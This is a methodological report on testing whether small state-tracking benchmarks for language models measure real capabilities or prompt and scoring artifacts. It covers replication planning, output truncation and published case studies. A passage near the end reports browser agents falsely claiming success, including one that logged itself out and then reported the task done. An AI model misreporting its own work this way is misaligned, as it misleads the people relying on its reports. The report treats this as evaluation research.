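# Testing by replication whether a small benchmark of multi-step state operations measures a capability or a prompt artifact

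## What these batteries are, and three explanations of their results

State tracking means following a situation through a series of changes and working out the final state. People do it when they read a log of spreadsheet edits, or a story in which a key passes from person to person. Language models need it for similar tasks and for reading code, where almost every line changes a value.

In the usual test, the tester gives the model a starting state and a list of instructions (set this value, swap those two, undo the last change) and asks for the final state. Many testers group the problems by type of instruction to get a profile as well as a score. A profile might show, for example, that the model overwrites values correctly but fails to undo changes. A set of problems used this way is called a battery. Small batteries are easy to write and take minutes to run, but their profiles are harder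 to interpret, because a failure on "undo" can come from bad luck, the way the tester asked the question, or something the model can't do.

### One item by hand

Three cells, red, blue and green, hold the numbers 4, 9 and 2. Four instructions follow.

| Step | Instruction | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | Set green to 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | Swap red and blue | 9 | 4 | 5 |
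| 3 | Set red to 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | Swap blue and green | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The state is the values in all the cells at one moment. A state operation, or operation, is an instruction that changes the state. An item consists of the starting state, the operations and the correct answer (here red 6, blue 5, green 4). Its depth is the number of operations, here four. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses "depth" in the same sense.

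Suppose the model answers red 6, blue 5, green 9. It may have skipped step 2, or it may have written blue's 9 into red and then copied red back into blue after the old 4 had been overwritten. Both errors lead to the same final state, so nobody can tell from the answer alone which one happened.

A wording is one textual form of an item. The wording above is a terse list of commands, while a story version could have Ann and Bob trade bags of marbles. Both are wordings of the same item only if the operations and the answer stay the same. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) write every swap as three copies through a temporary variable. Rewriting the item above this way would turn its two swaps into six operations and raise its depth to eight, so the result would be a different item.

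The answer protocol specifies how long the reply may be, what format it must use, whether the model may write out intermediate steps, and how the tester scores the reply. A sample is one response to one prompt, and a replicate is one additional complete pass through the battery.

### What real batteries contain

The best-known family of items comes from a task with boxes and objects that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven boxes, starting with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and so on. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to complete a sentence about the contents of Box 1, and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

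That item has depth three, but only two of its operations affect Box 1. A question about Box 5 would need no tracking, since the book that started there never moved. For this reason, Kim and colleagues (2024), who ran the task with 1 to 12 operations in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, split their results by the number of operations that affected the box in question. They also noticed that smaller models often strayed from the required format or left boxes out. A strict scoring script would count these replies as tracking failures.

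The StateBench-v1 dataset on Hugging Face, a public repository for models and data, is much larger. Its default configuration holds 10 million small programs in 36 task families, including overwriting, permutation, rule switching and checking whether two states are equivalent. A reference program computes every answer. Difficulty runs from level 0, where the sample rows have 8 logical units and a state load of 2, to level 6, with 512 units and a load of 14. The prompts also vary in presentation. Operations have plain names such as SET or arbitrary codes, their definitions come early or late in the prompt, and the answer is written as a name with an equals sign, a name with a colon, or JSON (a data format with braces and quotation marks). Its makers offer the dataset for training and keep their evaluation items separate and private.

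Petty and colleagues have a different benchmark that is also called StateBench. It has four tiers. In the easiest, a variable keeps its starting value. In the second, it can take a new constant value. In the third, it can change based on its own value (x becomes x + 5), and in the hardest, variables take each other's values, as in a swap. Items contain 8 to 64,000 assignments, and each comes in six renderings, from integer code to people moving between rooms.

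### An invented battery and its first run

The example used throughout this report is much smaller and is invented, so no real model produced its results. It has one item for each of twelve types of operation. Every item starts from three named cells, has depth four, and uses the command-list wording shown above. The model must give the final state on one line, without written steps, and a script compares that line with the answer key. The tester runs the battery once.

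| Operation | What it does | First run |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Gives an empty cell a value | Pass |
| Overwrite | Replaces a value with a new one | Pass |
| Delete | Empties a cell | Pass |
| Swap | Exchanges the values of two cells | Fail |
| Increment | Adds a number to a value | Pass |
| Copy | Writes one cell's value into another | Pass |
| Append | Adds an entry to the end of a list | Pass |
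| Conditional update | Changes a value only if a condition holds | Pass |
| Rename | Changes a cell's name and keeps its value | Pass |
| Repeat | Carries out the previous operation again | Pass |
| Undo | Cancels the previous operation | Fail |
| Restore from checkpoint | Returns the whole state to a marked point | Fail |

The three failures in this table, swap, undo and restore, all need a value that something else has since replaced, and the nine passes don't. The model may therefore lose old values once new ones arrive. That explanation is plausible, but there are 220 ways to pick three operations out of twelve, and an inventive reader could find an explanation for a fair number of them.

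### Chance, artifact or limit

The least interesting explanation is chance. A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose the model has the same 75% chance of success on every operation in the battery. A single run will then contain exactly three failures about one time in four, and which operations fail will be random.

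A prompt artifact is a pattern caused by the wording or the answer protocol, and it disappears when these change and the operations do not. The invented battery could produce one in several ways. If an item contains two undo commands in a row, the second could cancel one more change or the first undo. A checkpoint command could save the state before or after the operation on the same line. The answer key can also be wrong. Petty and colleagues print a sample item in each rendering in an appendix. The integer-code version lists final values that are each one lower than its assignments produce, while the spreadsheet version lists the correct values. The error may be confined to the printed example, but a script with such a key would mark every correct reply wrong.

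Published results indicate how large these effects can be. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on finding the result of two successive rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, the model usually copied the latest rearrangement as its answer and got 3 of 100 right. When it generated intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right.

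Changing the text can matter as much. Among open models, earlier studies with boxes and objects found robust tracking only in those with about 7 billion parameters or more and heavy training on code. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short natural stories and report human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. They suggest that the earlier thresholds may reflect the demands of the task. That seems plausible, though they changed more than the wording. They asked where an object ended up rather than what a box contains, and they scored the small models by whether the correct continuation got the higher probability. The comparison shows that the old threshold depended on the test, but not which part of the test was responsible.

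The remaining explanation is a stable limit, where the success rate on an operation stays low across new items and equivalent wordings. Tang and colleagues give reason to think that limits specific to one operation exist. They examined the internals of older models, chiefly CodeLlama-13B, and found that the model handles "remove" by tagging the object's name for suppression everywhere, not just for the box it was removed from. Such a tag should cause errors whenever the same object legitimately appears again. They predicted failures from this mechanism and then confirmed them in the model's behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards.

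The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when the tester tries again.

| Explanation | Exact rerun | Fresh items, same wording and protocol | New wordings | Changed answer protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Failures land on other operations | Failures land on other operations | Failures land on other operations | Failures land on other operations |
| Prompt artifact | Same three fail | Same three fail | Failures vanish if the wording caused them | Failures vanish if the protocol caused them |
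| Stable limit | Same three fail | Same three fail | Same three fail | Same three fail, unless the new protocol supplies what the model lacked |

An exact rerun can test whether the failures were due to chance, but it can't rule out an artifact. If the model had the same 75% chance of success on every item, the odds that swap, undo and restore would be exactly the three failures in the second run would be about 1 in 850. That kind of chance is therefore a very poor explanation for seeing the same three failures twice. But an artifact would repeat too, because an ambiguous sentence is still ambiguous the second time, and the same correct replies are still marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. A hundred identical reruns would only measure more precisely how often the model fails with this wording and protocol.

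An exact rerun is a limited test even of chance. Many testers set the model to choose its most probable word at every step, as Rezaee and colleagues did to make responses deterministic, so a second run nearly always repeats the first. The tester may also have happened to write one unusually hard swap item, which can only be checked with new items.

The three failures may have different explanations. The swap failure could reflect a real limit, the undo failure an ambiguous sentence, and the restore failure chance. The table applies to each operation separately, and lost values can be the common explanation only if all three failures survive replication.

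### Why "capability" needs conditions

The last cell in the table of predictions is the hardest to interpret. If the model fails without written steps and succeeds with them, a tester could describe the failure as an artifact of the protocol or as a real limit on what the model can do without writing, and both descriptions fit the facts.

Lee's run on the benchmark of Petty and colleagues shows how much this matters. The items were about 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), came from the tier where variables change by their own values, and allowed at most 16,384 tokens of output. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30. All 13 failures hit the output limit, so Lee did not count them as evidence of lost state. GPT-6 Sol solved 1 of 30 and hit the limit only twice. With four times the output limit and a higher reasoning setting, it solved only 4. With a tool for running code, it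 solved 25.

GPT-6 Sol can mostly track these states if it is allowed to write and run a program, but mostly can't if it has to reason in text. Anyone who doesn't count running code as tracking can exclude it, but has to state that in the claim. Because the answer depends on what the model is allowed to do, "capability" here means a success rate that holds across fresh items and equivalent wordings under stated conditions.

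The same caution applies to larger benchmarks. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions from a pool of about 100,000. It identifies negated actions ("Emma does not place the book on the shelf") as the dominant failure, with accuracy losses of 23 to 32%. The study varied the phrasing of the stories but used one prompt format, without examples of written reasoning. The finding is well supported under those conditions, but it doesn't establish whether negation would remain the main problem if the models worked through each story step by step.

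A tester also can't work out the missing conditions from theory. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer (the design behind most language models) that answers without written steps cannot correctly track certain kinds of shuffling at every input length. As Lee points out, this result does not establish the cause of errors on any finite input, so it can't explain a failed swap at depth four.

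The success rate can be treated as a behavioural surface, meaning that it varies with the operation, the depth, the wording and the answer protocol. In older work, Rezaee and colleagues measured how it changed with depth under two protocols. They asked which of two people stood to the left of the other after a series of swaps, a question that guessing gets right half the time. Without written steps, Llama 3 70B scored 100% at depth 0, 82% at depth 1 and 54% at depth 2. When it wrote out its reasoning, it scored 88% at depth 2 and still 84% at depth 10. A tester who used only one depth and one protocol could have concluded that this model tracks swaps well or that it does no better than guessing, depending on which depth and protocol they chose.

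Wording can also affect scores. Petty and colleagues found that small models scored almost perfectly on the easiest tier when the items were magic numbers scattered through an essay, but near chance when the same sequences were spreadsheet instructions.

A battery samples a few points of this surface. Twelve operations, five depths, six wordings and two answer protocols would give 720 combinations, and the invented battery tests twelve of them, once each.

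## A published case in which the answer protocol changed the result

The invented battery allows one line of output and no written steps. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, used much the same rules in a real probe of state tracking. In the first version, from March 2026, they presented the probe as a measure of something like working memory and reported that it predicts how well models do on longer tasks. In the November 2026 version, they compared several answer protocols on identical items and found that most of the failures disappear when models have more room to answer and may write out their steps.

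### The March version

One item in the March version begins, "A warehouse has 3 items: Widget=50, Gadget=30, Sprocket=20." The warehouse then ships 10 widgets, receives 25 gadgets and moves 5 sprockets to overflow storage. The correct final state is 40 widgets, 55 gadgets and 15 sprockets, and a script checks for an exact match. It's a slightly odd example to print, since each quantity changes only once and three separate sums would solve it. The benchmark was meant to test cumulative change, where each update acts on the result of the one before.

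The researchers tested 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on items of depth three, five and seven. The models had 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out their steps. For the 12 models with separate figures at each depth, mean accuracy fell from 51% at depth three to 30% at depth five and 19% at depth seven.

The main result was a correlation between how models ranked on the probe and how they ranked on a battery of ten agent tasks, in which a model has to carry out a job over several steps. The correlation, measured with Kendall's tau, was 0.612. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models pair by pair. A pair counts as an agreement if both rankings rank the same model higher, and as a disagreement if they put the two in opposite orders. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number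 of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so, leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on roughly four pairs in five.

That correlation is respectable, but ranking the same models by size alone gave 0.444, and the authors couldn't confirm that the probe predicted agent scores better than size did. They also ran the agent tasks only once per model.

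The ranking also depended on the prompt. Fifteen models answered the items both as bare text and inside a chat template, which marks the text as a user's message. The tau between the two rankings was 0.524, which means the template changed the order of 25 of the 105 pairs of models.

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, every model scored at least 93%, which left little basis for ranking them. Hou and colleagues argued that written steps bypass the bottleneck they had set out to test, so they treated the result as a limit on what the probe measures and not as a threat to its validity.

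The defence is that a test of mental arithmetic is still a test of mental arithmetic even if everyone passes with a pencil. This is reasonable if the low scores really did measure tracking without written steps, but the March version already contained two reasons for doubt. First, the scoring script misread the replies of two DeepSeek-R1 models, which the paper describes as verbose, although 88 of 90 responses contained the correct result. Second, the larger of those models stayed nearly perfect at every depth while all the others dropped sharply. DeepSeek trained its R1 models to write out their reasoning before they answer. If this one did so here, the best score on the probe came from the written steps that the probe was supposed to exclude.

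A version from May, titled *WMF-AM*, extended the core test to 28 models, including frontier ones. The first author's page for *WMF-AM* still gives the older result, with 20 models and the correlation of 0.612, so it does not show how much the account later changed.

### The November version

The later version covers 18 models, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and depths from 3 to 100. Its core items ask for one number after three to seven updates. A model can reply with at most 16 tokens, and the scoring rule accepts one integer as the answer. That limit is more than enough for a model that replies "12" and stops, but a model that begins by restating the starting values runs out of tokens before it finishes the calculation.

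| Test | Accuracy across 18 models |
|---|---|
| Single-step arithmetic | 84.9% |
| Core items, 16 tokens, one integer | 31.7% |
| Core items, larger output limit, written steps, answer on the last line | 88.0% |

Some of the drop from 84.9% to 31.7% may reflect a special difficulty with tracking, but errors also accumulate across steps. A model that gets each step right 84.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get about 61% of items right at depth three and 32% at depth seven. The measured 31.7% is at the bottom of that range, even before allowing for replies cut off at the length limit.

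That allowance changed some models' scores dramatically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 on the core items, and all 60 of its replies hit the 16-token limit. With more room and the instruction to write steps, it scored 60 out of 60. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 to 60. A tester who looked only at the first column of scores would have ranked Sonnet at the bottom on a task it could do perfectly.

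The core run shows that Sonnet did not follow the format. An integer takes up only a few tokens, so a reply that reaches 16 tokens must have started with something else, presumably the working. Because Sonnet never gave a number straight away, the run did not measure whether it can track these updates correctly without written steps.

Hou and colleagues changed the protocol in two stages. They first raised the output limit and let the script take the last integer in a longer reply, but left the instruction alone. This gained 195 correct answers. They then told the models to write out steps and put the answer on the last line, which gained another 400. So about a third of the improvement came from the higher output limit and the scoring change, and about two thirds from the new instruction.

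Neither stage isolates one cause. The first raised the output limit and also loosened the scoring rule, and some of the 195 replies may have been complete all along but contained an extra number. The second allowed the model to reason and also specified more clearly where to put the answer. Still, the size of the second stage's effect suggests that the output limit was not the whole problem.

### Which failures survived

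GPT-4.1-mini is the most useful model in the comparison because it replied in the required format from the start, so neither the 16-token limit nor the scoring rule could explain its errors. It got about 36 of 60 short calculations right, and its score stayed near 36 when the limit went up. The score rose only when the instruction allowed written steps. Unlike Sonnet's zero, the score of about 36 therefore measures how accurately the model answers without written steps.

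The results on the long items support the same conclusion. At depth 100 the models gave 360 replies, of which 329 were in the required format and three of those were correct. Format problems can therefore account for at most 31 of the failures. The other 326 were wrong numbers in the required format. From depth 50 onwards, no model got more than 10% right.

These figures could arise without a sudden breakdown at any depth. A model that makes an independent error on one step in twenty will finish a chain of 100 steps correctly less than 1% of the time. We would therefore expect a near-zero score at depth 100 from a model that is only somewhat unreliable at each step and has no opportunity to notice a mistake. The model still fails, and does so consistently under these conditions, but we can infer little from the score about where the difficulty begins.

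The corresponding check for the invented battery is to read the three failed replies. If the model wrote "red 6, blue 5" and then hit the limit, the swap failure resembles Sonnet's. If the model wrote a complete line with the wrong values, the failure resembles GPT-4.1-mini's, and the wording, the answer key or the model could still be the cause.

### Why writing steps down changes the task

A transformer computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If its reply has to begin with the final value, it must do all the computation for that value's first token in a single pass. If it can first write "after the second update, 17", the next pass can start from the 17. An item of depth seven then becomes seven small problems, each with its starting value already in the text.

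How the model works internally when it can't do this is a separate question. Tang and colleagues found that the models they examined retrieved and combined the relevant information at the last token. They found no step-by-step record, either across the tokens or through the layers, so the model may not be keeping a running total that it updates word by word.

A single pass can nevertheless handle more than one step per layer. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied transformers that track permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of items, and found that they learn two methods. One resembles an "associative scan", which repeatedly merges neighbouring operations into combined ones, so that eight operations need three rounds instead of eight. The other first uses parity (whether the permutation amounts to an odd or even number of swaps) to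 rule out some possible answers, then refines the rest with a scan. Models that learned the first method tended to generalise better.

So tracking state with written steps and tracking it without them are different computations. The March defence was right on this point, but in March the authors had no way to tell which of the two each model's score reflected.

Gains and losses can be added in any order, so a model can find the final total in an item about points or stock without representing the total after the second update. Swaps and overwrites can't be reordered this way, so a model's success rate on running sums is weak evidence about whether it can swap two cells, and no evidence about whether it can undo an operation.

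### Truncation in other tests

Testers should expect some replies to be truncated, meaning cut off by the output limit. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that output limits truncated 65% of responses on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 57% on MedQA, a medical test. It recommends limits that keep the rate under 5%. Even a generous limit can be too low. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, raising the limit for Qwen3.8-27B from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens increased its score by 3.2 points, to 70.0.

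But truncation can also be an easy excuse for failure, as a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi shows. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models' accuracy falls to zero beyond a certain number of disks. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had reached their output limits or stopped early to keep the answer short.

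The shortest solution for N disks has 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, and Lawsen allows about ten tokens per move. Fifteen disks therefore need 32,767 moves and more than 300,000 tokens, which is far beyond a limit of 64,000. For puzzles of this size the objection is plainly correct. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution, and reports very high accuracy at 15 disks, while conceding that the number of trials was small. (Writing a short recursive program is a different task from carrying out thirty thousand moves, so this doesn't show that the models could have done the latter.)

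An output limit does not easily explain why most of the models failed before nine disks, which need only 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. An earlier draft explained these failures by assuming that models must write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Commenters pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. The revised argument is that the models chose to stop. At least one model's reply says this, but a decision to stop is a different explanation from an output limit and is harder to test. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a retest with up to eight disks and 30,000 tokens. No reply was truncated, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the dominant factor.

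Lawsen had a stronger objection to another puzzle in the same study, which involved crossing a river by boat. Some of its larger instances had no solution, and the script scored every reply to them as a failure.

A tester can avoid much of this argument by recording how each reply ended before scoring it. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, did this for 2,550 outputs (Yinghan Hou, not Dengzhe Hou of the state-tracking probe). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 replies by Qwen models to mathematics problems ended without a final answer, as did 5 of 300 replies by DeepSeek models. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, no DeepSeek replies ended that way. Of the five that now reached an answer, three were correct and two were wrong.

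Two wrong out of five is a tiny sample, but larger ones confirm that letting truncated replies finish does not necessarily make them correct. In one comparison in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), 248 of 348 outputs from a Gemma model hit a limit of 40 tokens. Raising the limit to 256 reduced the number truncated to 60, but the number of correct answers stayed at 84. The replies that now finished were wrong or in the wrong format. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports a similar result for a set of problems selected as hard for a model. A larger limit reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set changed no more than it did in a repeat evaluation with the old limit.

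The number of truncated replies is an upper bound on the number of false failures caused by the limit. Finding the actual number requires rerunning the truncated items with a higher limit. All 60 of Sonnet's truncated replies were false failures, and none of Gemma's were.

### How stable the ranking was

Hou and colleagues also checked whether their scores were consistent across new items and new wordings. The correlation was 0.821 between random seeds, each of which generates a new set of items, and 0.674 between wordings. Models that did well on one set of items mostly did well on the next, and changing the wording altered the models' ranking more than changing the items did.

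Individual scores varied much more than these correlations suggest, by up to 40 percentage points across four sets of 15 items. On a set of 15, 40 points is six items. If a model's true success rate is 60% on every item, luck alone will produce a gap of at least six items between its best and worst sets about 16% of the time. With six such models, the chance that at least one of them shows a gap this large is about two in three. A spread of 40 points somewhere in the results is therefore unsurprising, and no reason to think that a model is erratic or that one of the sets was unusually hard.

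The March figures fit this too. The standard deviation between sets averaged about 11 points for part of the sample, and chance alone would produce 10 to 13 points in a model with a true rate between 20% and 50%.

The evidence for a link to practical performance held up less well. The November version no longer mentions the ten agent tasks and instead uses a December 2025 snapshot of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models call software functions. Core accuracy correlated with the leaderboard at 0.449, while single-step arithmetic correlated at 0.716. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't establish that arithmetic is the better predictor, but they remove the main reason to think that cumulative tracking predicts something that single-step arithmetic doesn't.

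The answer protocol may also partly explain the low correlation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks last because it scored zero for writing too much. If it calls functions better than most of the smaller models, as seems likely, that zero lowers the correlation for a reason unrelated to tracking.

In March the authors had acknowledged several limits of their evidence. Their claims covered only open-weight models in English, answering without written steps and always choosing the most probable word. Six of the 20 models belonged to the Qwen family and three to DeepSeek, so the sample contained fewer independent cases than its size suggests. They had not established why difficulty with running totals should carry over to agent tasks. They also listed instruction-following among the rival explanations that their checks had made less likely but not ruled out, and it later turned out to matter a great deal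 for the Claude models.

All 18 models in the November version date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The problem with the protocol is less likely to become outdated, because a stronger model that shows its working before it answers will hit a 16-token limit as Sonnet did.

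## Stating the claim and planning the replication

The claim "The model cannot undo" is too vague to test because it omits the conditions that decide whether it is true. If a tester had claimed that "Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot keep a running total", they could have cited its score of zero under the 16-token limit, and a critic could have cited its perfect score with written steps. More runs under either condition would not have settled the argument.

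### Turning the undo failure into a claim

For the invented battery, a version that new data could refute would be:

> On fresh items of depth four, with reasoning off and one line of output, this version of the model solves undo items at a rate at least 25 percentage points below its average on the nine operations it passed in the first run.

| Part of the claim | Choice for the invented battery |
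|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier that comes back with each reply |
| Date | One named week for all replies |
| Reasoning setting | Off |
| Answer protocol | Final state on one line, no written steps, at most 100 tokens |
| Depth range | Four operations only |
| Population of items | Three-cell items from one generator, where the answer depends on the undo |
| Comparison level | Average success rate on the nine operations that passed the first run |
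| Size of gap | At least 25 percentage points |

A product name can cover several versions of a model, so the tester needs the identifier. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a program that compared the identifier in every reply with the expected one and stopped if they differed. The tester also needs the date, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) recommends recording the identifier, the date and the full text of every prompt.

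The population of items needs the most thought. Suppose an item overwrites red with 7, undoes that, and then sets red to 3. The final state is the same whether or not the model carried out the undo, so a pass doesn't show that it can undo. The operation being undone also matters, because the model can undo "add 5" by subtracting 5, but to undo an overwrite it has to recover a value that the current state no longer contains. The generator therefore places every undo after an overwrite and rejects items whose answer would be the same without the undo. If the suspicion about lost values is right, undoing an addition should be much easier, and the tester can record that as a separate prediction.

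The comparison level leaves out swap and restore because they are also suspect, and including them could make the gap look smaller. The nine other operations scored 100% in the first run only because the tester picked operations that had passed. They can fail on fresh items, so the comparison is fair.

### What each kind of replication can rule out

A tester can repeat the battery in several ways, each changing something different.

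| What changes | A repeated failure rules out | It leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact rerun) | Little more than a random slip | An odd item, the wording, the protocol, a wrong answer key |
| Items, from the same generator | One unusually hard item or one mistyped answer | The wording, the protocol, an error in the generator |
| Wording | A confusing sentence in the original | The protocol, or an ambiguity that all the wordings share |
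| Answer protocol | The original output limit, format or scoring rule | An error in the items or their answers |
| Model version | A quirk of one version | Any artifact that affects both versions |
| Team | Mistakes in the first team's code, if the second team writes its own | Assumptions the teams share, such as what "undo" means |

Failures that disappear are sometimes harder to interpret than failures that persist. If the model fails to undo an operation on the original item but succeeds on most new ones, the first failure was probably due to chance or an odd item. But if one version of the model fails and the next succeeds, the newer version may be better at undoing or only better at interpreting a badly written instruction, so its success can't show why the earlier version failed.

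Rescoring the saved replies is also useful, but it isn't replication. The online chapter *Replication Studies* uses "replication" only for work with new data and calls a new analysis of the old data a reproducibility check. For a battery with a suspect answer key, that check takes little work and should come first.

Psychologists distinguish direct replication, which repeats the original method as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by a deliberately different method. *The role of replication studies in ecology* treats the two as ends of a continuum. Direct replication tests whether the original result is reliable, and conceptual replication tests whether it generalises. An exact rerun of the battery is the most direct replication, a run with fresh items is close to it, and a story about Ann and Bob trading marbles is well towards the conceptual end.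 There is no agreed boundary between the two, and FORRT's glossary entry *Direct replication* advises discussing the relevant differences between the studies instead of arguing about how exact the copy is.

In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, rather than as a repeat of the procedure. This definition is useful for checking a planned wording. If the tester would take a failure on the marble story as support for the undo claim, but would dismiss a success because "stories are easier", the story isn't a replication of that claim.

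Conceptual replications give the tester more choices, and so more ways to get the expected answer. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* cites a marketing journal that favoured conceptual replications, where all but 4 of 30 published replications gave results very similar to the originals, a suspiciously high rate for the field. The same paper reports a meta-analysis in which researchers' own conceptual replications did not make their findings more likely to survive direct replication by independent teams.

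The tester should therefore try fresh items in the original wording before trying new wordings. If the tester starts with the marble story and the failure disappears, the story may have removed an artifact, or there may never have been a failure to explain. New wordings are still necessary because, as de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, any single experiment may be an artifact of its task or materials. They combined three paraphrases with ten layouts to get 30 versions of each prompt.

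### Two claims that did not carry over

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (June 2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to replicate five well-known effects of prompts on reasoning. They tested six models on 750 items, which they selected by hand because many of the usual benchmark questions contained errors. The original study of adding "Let's think step by step" to a question had reported an average improvement of about 36%, but the average in the replication was zero. Telling the model that it was an expert, or that the answer mattered to the user's career, produced gains of about 1%.

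A plan can prevent researchers from picking the best prompt after seeing the scores. The career prompt's inventors tried eleven emotional phrases and claimed a relative improvement of 115% on one set of tasks, but that figure depended on such a choice. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the published figures that the average phrase improved results by only 4.42%.

The step-by-step result is harder to interpret. This conceptual replication used newer models and different questions, so it can't show that the original finding was wrong for the original models. The ordinary prompt also allowed reasoning. GPT-4o's responses averaged 531 characters without the step-by-step instruction and 931 with it, so the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning. The researchers suspected that newer models had learned to reason step by step by default.

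The benefit of repeating the question replicated only for the two Llama 3 models. I would not count the other four models as failed replications, because the original gain was just 2.7 points. With 750 items, a real gain of that size would usually miss statistical significance unless the model already scored well above 90%.

Later work suggests the answer protocol matters here. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt. When they asked models not to reason, they found significant gains in 47 of 70 comparisons and no significant losses. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, they found 5 gains and 1 loss in 28 comparisons. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which would make a second copy redundant. This can't fully explain the difference, since the original study also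 found gains with step-by-step reasoning, in older models.

The effect of a prompting technique can also depend on the model version. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared five techniques on 218 programming tasks. The gains from structured prompts shrank or reversed from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o, but persisted from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. Their Mistral comparison is less informative because the newer model was also far larger. They published a table of what they kept and changed from the earlier study, and any replication of a battery could include a similar table.

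The second case comes from a developer who tested browser agents, in which a language model clicks and types on web pages. In 2026 the developer found that in 34 of 89 runs, an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B logged in to a site, clicked the logout link, and then reported success. The developer claimed that these silent failures were a general property of browser agents, and built two new tasks to reproduce them, one with a single click and one with a login and a change of page. Neither task produced a silent failure in ten runs, and the developer retracted the claim.

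That was the right decision, although ten runs aren't enough to show that the failure never happens elsewhere. If the failure rate had stayed at 38%, the chance of ten clean runs in a row would have been less than 1%. At a rate of 10%, it would be about one in three.

The original claim combined falsely reporting success with undoing a login, and further tests showed that it should have separated them. On a task that involved counting elements, two other models falsely reported success, one in 18 of 20 runs and the other in all 20, yet both completed the login task every time. False reports of success were common, but among the models tested only Llama undid its own login.

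The provider then withdrew the Llama model, so the developer could no longer extend the original series. The model's weights are public, so somebody could run it elsewhere, but the serving software might differ.

### Fixing the decision rule before the data

The tester applies the rule below separately to swap, undo and restore, using fresh items in five wordings. One wording is the original list of commands, and the other four are new. Each wording includes a positive control, a set of items the model should get right if the test works, such as copying out an unchanged state. A wording counts only if the model gets at least 90% of its control items right. "Gap" means how far the model's score falls below the comparison level.

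| Verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| Stable weakness | A gap of at least 25 points in at least four of the five wordings |
| Chance | A gap below 10 points in at least four wordings, including the original |
| Prompt artifact | A gap of at least 25 points in the original wording, but below 10 in at least three others |
| Undecided | Anything else, including a failed positive control in two or more wordings |

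The tester also repeats the items with a higher output limit and a more tolerant scoring script. If a gap of 25 points or more then falls below 10 points, the tester classifies it as an artifact, regardless of the results for different prompt wordings. If the gap closes only when the model may write out its steps, the tester still counts it as a weakness, because the claim covers only answers without written steps.

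The 25-point threshold is arbitrary, but it should be large because "cannot undo" suggests a big deficit and a small battery can't reliably detect a small one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, illustrate the danger of a low threshold. They asked models which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, using 100 pairs in which neither day was lower on average. They counted a prompt or setting as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Of the 44 false effects they found, 32 (73%) did not recur on the next model released.

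Thomas and colleagues conclude that results tuned to one model often fail to transfer to the next, but many of the effects they found may have been luck. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, and only 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and setting in their published results reached the 53% threshold. A combination picked at random would therefore miss it 76% of the time, which is close to the 73% rate of failed transfer they found. Their advice to commit to a plan before the model to be tested exists is still sound, because lucky results also tend not to repeat.

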